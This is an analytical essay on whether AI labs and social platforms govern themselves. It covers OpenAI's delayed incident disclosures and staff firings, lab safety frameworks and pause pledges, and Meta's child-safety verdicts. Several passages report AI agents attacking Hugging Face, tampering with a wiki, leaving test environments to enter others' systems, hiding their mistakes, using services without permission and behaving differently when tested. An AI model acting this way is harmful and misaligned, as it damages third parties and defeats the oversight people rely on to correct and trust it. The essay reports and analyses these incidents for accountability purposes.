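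It is debatable whether the wiki incident met that definition. An outside expert thought the agents' tampering with the site amounted to attempted hacking, and OpenAI disagreed. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI, but wouldn't say when. American law didn't require OpenAI to report the incident. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to tell them.

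| Incident | When it happened | First public report | OpenAI's public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 21 July |
| **German wiki** | From May, for about two months | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | After the Reuters report |
| **Six other cases** | From October 2025 | OpenAI, 16 September | 16 September |

On 9 September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 other websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). The same day, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI to list every such incident, quoting an employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Later that month, The New York Times reported incidents involving an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. Altman said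 of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

OpenAI published a disclosure procedure on 16 September, with reports on six cases, such as models hiding their mistakes or using file-hosting sites without permission. OpenAI says in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* that it observed the behaviour within the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest case to October, so OpenAI may have taken months to notice it.

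Under the procedure, any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to report cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties generally go on a slower track, and legal or security obligations can delay the release of details. Because the wiki belonged to a third party, an identical incident might well go on the slower track. An employee who disagrees with a decision to keep a case private can appeal to senior leaders, but they also have the most to lose from publishing it.

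### The October dismissals

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had examined the breach. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it didn't link to METR or Hugging Face (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also shared a memo with NPR reporters in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment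 to safety*, 2026). OpenAI said it agreed with the three employees' safety recommendations. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement saying that it needed "a high degree of trust".

The three gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and said they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Each described a different explanation from the company:

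- Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been trying to get several labs to keep their models' reasoning readable, and said he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang said the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

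Later reporting may help OpenAI's case. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, a safety group that had also worked on the investigation. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists unauthorised communication channels and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. If staff discussed company business in those chats, OpenAI may have had grounds to dismiss them whatever they wrote. But many people use disappearing messages out of habit, and the researchers said OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it.

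Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. OpenAI's vagueness is weak evidence for either account, since lawyers often tell employers to say little about a dismissal in case of a lawsuit. OpenAI could show the alleged violations to an independent investigator without publishing them.

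In a letter dated 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked what the three had shared and with whom. Citing The New York Times, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned this when it replied to an earlier letter from Casar in August.

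The dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators, even if all three researchers deserved them. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 2% chance that talking to an evaluator will make her lose a job and shares worth $3 million. Her expected loss is $60,000, and most of the benefit from talking goes to other people. OpenAI could lower that estimate by publishing clear rules on what staff may share, which the dismissed researchers asked for.

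### Industry ties in outside research

University researchers could study the harms that companies don't, but many also depend on the companies for money or data. Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked at social media research in top scientific journals and reported in January 2026 that half of the papers had ties to the industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties were undisclosed. If these figures are right, more than a quarter of all the papers had an undisclosed tie, as did at least a third of the papers that declared no tie.

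Research with industry ties paid less attention to the effects of platform-wide features, such as ranking systems. This doesn't prove that companies steered researchers away from those features, since companies may prefer to work with people who already study other topics, and scientists who need platform data often have to cooperate with the companies. Either way, fewer people study the features that companies have the strongest commercial reasons to protect.

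Financial ties between academics and technology companies are common in AI too. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined AI faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding was known had received money from large technology companies. Company funding doesn't make a result wrong. Strauss and colleagues found that universities neglected high-stakes uses of AI almost as much as companies did, so academic research has not filled the gap companies left.

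### Good reasons for silence

Companies have reasons for secrecy other than avoiding blame. Safety research often uses private messages or children's data, which a company should not publish. A detailed account of a security hole can help attackers until everyone affected has fixed it, so OpenAI was probably right not to name the vulnerable software when it first disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and leaking them can damage safety work. The dismissed researchers said that the press leak about Astra undermined their attempt to get labs to agree on limits for models that people can't monitor.

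These reasons usually justify withholding details rather than the main result. For example, a company could publish the percentage of adverts on its platform that are scams, or the number of times its AI agents have left their test environment, without revealing personal data or giving competitors much help.

Companies that disclose harm attract punishment, while a company that never looked for harm appears safe. After a scandal, executives may conclude that they should have done less research into harm, as some Meta employees say theirs did after Haugen's leak. OpenAI took a similar risk when it published six incidents in September, which drew headlines that a lab publishing none avoided. If regulators treat a long list of reported incidents as proof that a company is dangerous, companies will report fewer incidents.

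### A rule that would reward measurement

One remedy is to stop courts from using a company's own safety research against it. That would remove the penalty for studying a harm, but it wouldn't give the company a reason to fix the harm. A better rule would have courts presume that a company that failed to measure a serious and foreseeable harm knew what a competent study would have found, so that avoiding the research wouldn't reduce its liability.

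The earlier example shows the difference. Suppose the platform thinks there is a 50% chance that its product causes $400 million of harm and a 50% chance that it causes none. The fix still costs $50 million. Victims can recover 5% of any harm if nobody has studied it and 30% if the platform has. Ignoring the price of the study itself, the platform's expected costs are:

| Rule | Without a study | With a study | What the platform does |
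|---|---|---|---|
| **Present incentives** | $10 million | $25 million | Avoids the study |
| **Courts can't use the study** | $10 million | $10 million | Has no reason to study the harm or fix it |
| **Courts presume knowledge** | $50 million | $25 million | Studies the harm and fixes it if it is real |

Under the third rule, a platform that neither studies nor fixes the harm has a 50% chance of paying $120 million, or $60 million on average. Buying the fix without a study is cheaper, at $50 million. With a study, the platform buys the fix only if the harm is real, which lowers the average cost of the fix to $25 million. The study is therefore worth up to $25 million to the platform.

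Courts would still need to know what a competent study would have found, so someone outside the company would need access to its data. The company should also have to register each study before seeing the results and publish the main figure by a fixed date, with exceptions for personal data and unfixed security holes. Otherwise it could run several studies and withhold those whose results it disliked.

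The rule would also need minimum standards, because a company could satisfy a vague duty with a study too small to find anything. If a harm affects one user in 200, a random sample of 100 users has a 61% chance of including no one affected. With a sample of 2,000, that chance falls below 1 in 20,000.

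## Whether AI labs have kept their safety commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following July. Among other things, they promised to have experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protect their models' weights from theft, report on their models' capabilities and empower their trust and safety teams. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

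Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) published the first comprehensive check two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' own wording, and applied them to all 16 companies. Two researchers scored each of the 480 items separately. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if it had published sufficient evidence itself by the end of 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count for or against it.

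The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with four points, or 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. These figures include a zero for Palantir, a data analysis company. In the detailed results, Palantir instead gets full marks by default because it doesn't build frontier models, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Either way, no company that builds frontier models earned all three points.

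Only Google and Inflection, a chatbot start-up, passed the indicator on empowering trust and safety teams. To pass, a company had to publicly identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google's team reviews products before launch, and Inflection's could block malicious users and add safeguards. OpenAI had written about its board's Safety and Security Committee, but Wang and colleagues found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also failed.

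### What the scores measure

These failures don't show that 14 companies ignored their safety staff. Meta, for example, had a large trust and safety operation throughout this period. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence of the teams' resources and authority, but only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything. A company could keep the other seven and still score zero on them. Labs also have good reason to say little about how they guard their model weights, because the details could help someone steal them.

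The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct seemed to contradict it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research because it had published its Preparedness Framework. Reports in May 2024 that OpenAI had denied its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised could not lower that score. The evidence for Inflection's safety team dated from 2023, before Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

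The study therefore measures disclosure, which can differ a lot from conduct. A company that kept 28 of the 30 promises but documented only 14 of them would score 47%, while one that kept 18 and documented them all would score 60%.

It is also hard to tell whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies described what their models can do, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-made images and audio, is inflated because companies whose models produce neither got full marks. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they have done to meet it and what they would have done without it.

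### A promise that outsiders could check

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. Because the promise was to publish, disclosing a framework by then was enough to keep it.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that have published a frontier safety policy, up from one in September 2023. Ten of the 12 were among the original Seoul signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The other six signatories are not on the list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no such policy in June 2026.

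Most signatories therefore kept a promise that required little of them. The promise was much less specific about how strict a framework had to be, so counting documents doesn't show whether a policy is demanding or weak.

### The July 2026 grades

For the *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The evidence included company documents, press reports, test results and a survey of the companies. The experts graded against fixed standards rather than on a curve, but each decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

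| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Safety framework | Existential safety | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| **OpenAI** | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| **Meta** | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | Yes |
| **Z.ai** | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
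| **xAI** | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| **DeepSeek** | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| **Mistral** | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

"Existential safety" mostly concerns whether a lab has a credible plan for preventing AI from escaping human control. No lab has such a plan yet, and this area lowers the overall grades a good deal. Without it, Anthropic would average about 2.9, nearly a B. Whether leaving it out would be fairer depends on whether a company should get a decent grade for building something it doesn't know how to control.

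The Future of Life Institute's index also rewards openness. The five companies that answered its survey averaged 1.8, compared with 0.6 for the four that didn't, and answering the survey is one of the indicators. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor safety.

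The institute isn't neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the institute's index penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safeguards. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from a university institute, also concludes that responsible AI practice is not keeping up with the spread of AI.

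Some of the reviewers' most useful findings don't depend on the grades. OpenAI's leaders can still overrule its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives its board no specified power over releases. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. That gap mattered in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing.

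### How the promises to pause changed

Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. The policy affected at least one launch. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the policy's threshold for helping people make biological or chemical weapons.

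OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself. Several conditions apply:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed.
- It must judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
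- It must announce the adjustment publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's.

OpenAI reasons that a rival's dangerous model raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less harm. For example, if criminals can already download a model that writes computer viruses, blocking the same help in ChatGPT achieves little.

The reasoning is sound when the two models would help the same people do the same things, but the clause becomes a problem if every lab adopts it. Suppose four labs have safeguards that score 80 out of 100 and a fifth has safeguards that score 30. Each of the four could drop to 31 and still be more protective than the fifth. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

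Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its framework replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a weaker promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors were doing. FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure* quotes Anthropic's explanation that pausing while less careful developers "plowed ahead could result in a world that is less safe". The framework provides for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and the index's reviewers still rated it the best of the nine, but one wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had backslid on its own commitments.

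The earlier example of two racing labs can test Anthropic's argument. When both labs went fast, each had a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and the total risk was 19%. If one lab stops and the other's risk stays the same, the total falls to 10%. Stopping alone would therefore increase the total risk only if it raised the other lab's risk from 10% to more than 19%.

Anthropic would say it is more careful than its rivals. If its own risk were only 2%, the total with both labs racing would be about 12%, and a pause would backfire if it raised the rival's risk from 10% to just over 12%. That could happen if the rival had been copying Anthropic's safety practices or using its research. The argument is reasonable for a lab that is much safer than its competitors and has some influence over them. But Anthropic is judging its own safety and influence, and it would lose much business if it judged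 them to be low.

By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for restraint again. Within days of each other, they endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that other well-resourced labs in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute objects that the proposals don't define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. A conditional pause addresses the competition problem better than a promise to stop alone, but it doesn't require a company to do anything until its rivals agree.

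### Models withheld and training paused

In April 2026 Anthropic described a model called Mythos that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. It had found thousands across nearly every major operating system and web browser, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and didn't release a comparable model to the public until June, when it launched Fable 5 with added safeguards.

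This looks like real restraint. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of a remarkably capable model, and a competitor might have launched something similar in the meantime. Caution was also partly in the company's interest, since a wave of break-ins using Mythos would have led to lawsuits and infuriated the government.

Two other restrictions that summer are weaker evidence for self-governance because the government ordered or requested them. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its launch, citing national security. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the government's request, before releasing it to everyone on 9 July.

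OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is better evidence that a framework can interrupt work in progress, because the company's rules required safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level. But OpenAI announced the pause about four weeks after it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models, so it might have paused even without a framework. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September is weaker evidence of reliability, because it also suited customers.

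Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it kept its limits on military use. From 2024 to 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military applications of their models. But in February 2026, the same month it weakened its promise to pause, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

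A company can keep such a limit only if it knows what the customer does. In June an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the model, but that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If the company doesn't know how its model was used, outsiders can hardly check whether it kept its promise.

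### Incidents the labs reported themselves

The 2023 commitments asked companies to work towards sharing information about dangerous abilities and safety risks. By the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues had found evidence of an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government at only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The labs told the public much more in 2026. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta reported an incident too. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published an account of how its agents had coordinated during the Hugging Face attack. The German wiki case shows that OpenAI could also be slow to disclose incidents.

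These reports are evidence of candour, because each gave critics and possible plaintiffs something to use against the company. They are also evidence that the labs' containment had failed, so a scorecard that gives points for reporting an incident should deduct points for the incident itself.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The two-page document says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

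1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter systems they were not meant to enter.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

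The first layer, OpenAI's own monitoring, missed the Hugging Face attack for days. A team that checked the monitoring, or an outside auditor, might have found the weakness beforehand. The fourth layer should ensure that a warning like the one two employees reportedly gave executives reaches directors who aren't responsible for a launch.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start and said its purpose was to give the public and customers confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies are committed to them regardless. For now, the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump, who wants the industry to police itself, called it morally binding.

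A test of accountability from political theory helps to show what the accord lacks. It requires that someone can see what the company does, demand an explanation and impose consequences. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) uses this test, among other criteria, to compare six ways of governing AI. Rost finds that the US Food and Drug Administration meets all three conditions when it regulates medical devices that use AI, because it publishes summaries of its decisions, has advisory committees and can take a product off the market. Rost considers labs' voluntary commitments the weakest of the six.

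The accord partly meets the first two conditions inside each company, since directors would see the auditors' reports and could question managers about them. The four layers don't make those reports public or set a level of risk at which a lab must stop, and nobody outside the company can punish it for ignoring its auditor. The directors who would have to act also oversee the company's commercial success.

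Shareholder lawsuits are one possible indirect penalty. Directors have a duty of oversight, so an auditor's written report could help shareholders sue a board that ignored it, at least if the auditor had found something illegal.

Auditors also face a technical problem because, as Rost notes, recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Even if a company gave an auditor full access and published all the findings, they might still be wrong about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

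### Signs of compliance since September

Two months is a short time to set up an audit, and there is little public evidence of compliance. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), published in November by partners at the accounting firm EY, recommends more active oversight by boards. EY sells audits and consulting, so this shows that it expects demand for those services, not that any lab has complied.

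Outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company then widened its coverage. This is roughly what the third layer calls for, but the accord may not have been the reason for the change.

The accord is at least public, unlike the voluntary framework that the White House and leading AI companies had agreed on in early August. The government kept that framework's rules private, which annoyed smaller labs and means outsiders can't check whether companies follow them.

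### Cheap and expensive promises

A company's record tells outsiders most when keeping a promise was expensive. Arranged roughly by cost, the promises with a known outcome look like this:

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Describe what models can do** (16 companies) | Almost none | All 16 did |
| **Publish a safety framework** (16 companies) | Small | At least ten did |
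| **Limit military use** (Anthropic) | A Pentagon contract | Anthropic gave up the contract |
| **Give Superalignment 20% of computing power** (OpenAI) | Large | OpenAI reportedly never did |
| **Have safeguards during training at the Critical level** (OpenAI) | Delay to a major project | OpenAI paused one training run |
| **Pause if safety measures fall behind** (Anthropic) | Possibly the company's place in the race | Anthropic replaced the promise |

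Labs nearly always kept their least demanding safety commitment and mostly kept the next least demanding one. Their record on the more demanding commitments is mixed, and there are too few of these to calculate a meaningful success rate for any lab.

A lab's record on promises that are hard to keep is better evidence of its reliability than its record on easy ones. Suppose that a reliable lab keeps 90% of its hard promises and an unreliable one keeps 30%, while both keep all their easy ones. An observer who initially thinks a lab is equally likely to be either kind would learn nothing about its reliability from seeing it keep a hundred easy promises. Seeing it keep one hard promise would raise the probability that it is reliable to 75%, and seeing it break one would lower the probability to 12.5%.

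Labs don't always seem to give in to commercial pressure. Anthropic's lost contract and OpenAI's pause are hard to explain if labs care only about revenue. But the record gives no assurance that a lab would keep a promise that threatened its competitive position. The closest test was the promise to pause, which four leading labs weakened or dropped.

Counting broken promises would miss cases where a lab rewrites a promise before it applies, since the lab hasn't technically broken it. Labs could make their frameworks more informative by promising to give, for example, a year's notice before weakening them. If a model reached a danger threshold during that year, the old rule would still apply, and outsiders would find out whether the lab followed it.

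## Whether platforms' self-governance has reduced harm to users

AI labs have had written safety commitments for only a few years, and the worst harms those commitments cover have not happened. Platforms have policed themselves for more than two decades, and people have come to harm on them throughout, so their record can show whether self-governance protects users as well as whether companies keep their promises. Whether it has protected users depends heavily on the type of harm.

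### Spam and known images

Platforms do best against spam, which they have strong commercial reasons to fight. In the first quarter of 2019 Facebook disabled 2.2 billion fake accounts, most of them within minutes of registration. It had 2.4 billion monthly users at the time and estimated that about 5% of its active accounts were still fake.

Platforms are also good at recognising images that somebody has already identified as illegal. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns a picture into a string of numbers, called a hash, that barely changes if someone resizes the picture or saves it at a lower quality. PDQ, a similar system that Facebook published in 2019, produces hashes made of 256 ones and zeros. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 places, and the software normally treats two pictures as the same if their hashes differ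 in 31 or fewer. A platform can therefore check uploads against a shared list of hashes of known child abuse images without holding the images.

US law requires platforms to report child abuse images that they find but not to look for them, though many do. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the nonprofit that receives the reports, got more than 36 million in 2023. When Facebook examined its reports from October and November 2020, over 90% of the material was identical or very similar to something it had already reported, and copies of six videos made up more than half of the material.

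In December 2020, new European privacy rules made it legally risky to scan private messages, and Facebook stopped this voluntary searching in the EU. Over the next 18 weeks, reports about the EU fell by 58%. Children were presumably no safer, so the number of reports reflects how hard companies search more than how much abuse occurs. Matching also helps earlier victims by reducing the circulation of their pictures, but it does little for children whose abuse began recently, because it can't recognise new images.

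In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. In March 2019 a gunman live-streamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook said that it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, including 1.2 million that it blocked during upload. The other 300,000 were posted before Facebook removed them, partly because people kept editing the video. Facebook found more than 800 visibly different versions.

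Shared lists can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly adds a video, others may remove it too, and outsiders can't inspect the database to find the error. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek calls such arrangements "content cartels". Human rights groups have questioned the forum about the removal of videos that were evidence of war crimes.

### What prevalence figures leave out

Some platforms publish prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, which is more informative than a count of removals. Facebook put the prevalence of hate speech at 0.10–0.11% in the third quarter of 2020 and at about 0.02% by early 2022. YouTube's figure for all rule-breaking videos was 0.16–0.18% in late 2020, down more than 70% in three years.

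These are large improvements, but users can still be exposed to a lot of hate speech when its prevalence is low. Suppose someone views 1,000 posts a week and 0.02% of posts contain hate speech. If the hate speech is spread evenly, the chance of seeing some is about 18% in a given week (1 − 0.9998^1000) and almost 100% over a year. In reality, some users will see none and others will see a great deal.

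Prevalence also leaves out harm that the platform doesn't count. In a 2021 survey by Instagram's own staff, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the app in the previous week. Prevalence figures miss many such advances because they arrive in private messages or break no rule when read in isolation. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director who made the survey public, argues that companies should publish survey results like this alongside prevalence.

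Companies mostly check their own figures. Meta paid the accounting firm EY to audit its enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021, and EY concluded that Meta had stated them fairly. The audit gives some assurance that Meta had not invented the numbers, but EY tested whether Meta had correctly applied its own definitions. European law has since made outside audits compulsory for the largest platforms.

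### The verdicts of March 2026

In 2026 juries examined the harms to children that prevalence figures miss. On 24 March, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had unfairly taken advantage of children's inexperience. Lee (2026), in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, describes the evidence:

- State investigators had opened accounts while posing as children, and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and how Meta responded.
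- The jury saw internal correspondence and reports on child safety, and heard from executives, engineers, whistleblowers and psychiatric experts.
- Teachers described disruption in schools, including schemes to blackmail children with sexual images.
- Jurors considered specific public statements by Mark Zuckerberg, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri and Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis. They also considered whether Meta had hidden what it knew, for example about children under 13 using its apps.

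Employees and outside experts had repeatedly warned Meta about these dangers, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law*. Meta's lawyers replied that the company discloses the risks and works to remove harmful content, though some gets through. One lawyer told the jury that Meta invests in safety partly because "it is good for business", the standard defence of self-governance.

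The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In August a judge added $567 million after ruling that Meta had created a public nuisance. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that the judge said features such as endless scrolling and autoplay contributed to depression, self-harm and eating disorders. Of that $567 million, $420 million is for treatment.

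The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Her lawyers focused on design features rather than on users' posts, which section 230 covers. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

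These verdicts address what Meta and YouTube did wrong and don't measure how much harm the companies' safety teams prevented. A jury could correctly find that Meta misled parents even if its safety team had halved the number of children predators reached.

Another New Mexico case, over privacy, misinformation and hate speech, tested a wider range of Meta's public claims. A jury found 26 wilful falsehoods and almost 44 million violations of the same consumer law (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). The maximum penalty would have been $219 billion. On 21 October the judge reduced it to $25 billion, an amount that grows by 15% a year (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

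The table compares the sums with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion and includes the settlement that Meta reached with most US states in August.

| Case | Sum | Share of Meta's 2025 revenue | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New Mexico, child safety** | $942 million | 0.5% | Meta said in August it would appeal |
| **Los Angeles, one user** | $6 million, from Meta and YouTube | 0.003% | Judge refused a new trial in June; both companies appealed in July |
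| **47 states, child safety** | $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion over ten years | 6% to 8.5% | Judge approved the settlement on 26 August |
| **New Mexico, privacy and other claims** | $25 billion | 12% | Judge set the sum on 21 October |

Investors "seemed to shrug off" the $942 million, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). It equals about six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which was about $60 billion. An award to a single injured user is far smaller, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

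### The settlement with 47 states

The states' case against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. A week later, lawyers showed an Instagram design director a 2023 presentation on regulation that he had co-written. One slide read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." He said he didn't remember writing it. Meta settled the next morning, according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026).

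Every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas joined the settlement. The California Attorney General's Office (2026), in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, lists the main requirements for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a default block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., which again only a parent can lift
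- no notifications overnight or during school hours, by default
- no visible counts of likes or reactions
- no image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that isn't personalised
- a response within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content
- stronger tools for parents, and upkeep of Meta's existing limits on what teenagers see

Meta must also do more to detect teenagers who pose as adults and to remove children under 13. An independent auditor will check compliance, and Meta must not make misleading statements about its safety features. Scientific American reports that a new research foundation will study teenagers' well-being online.

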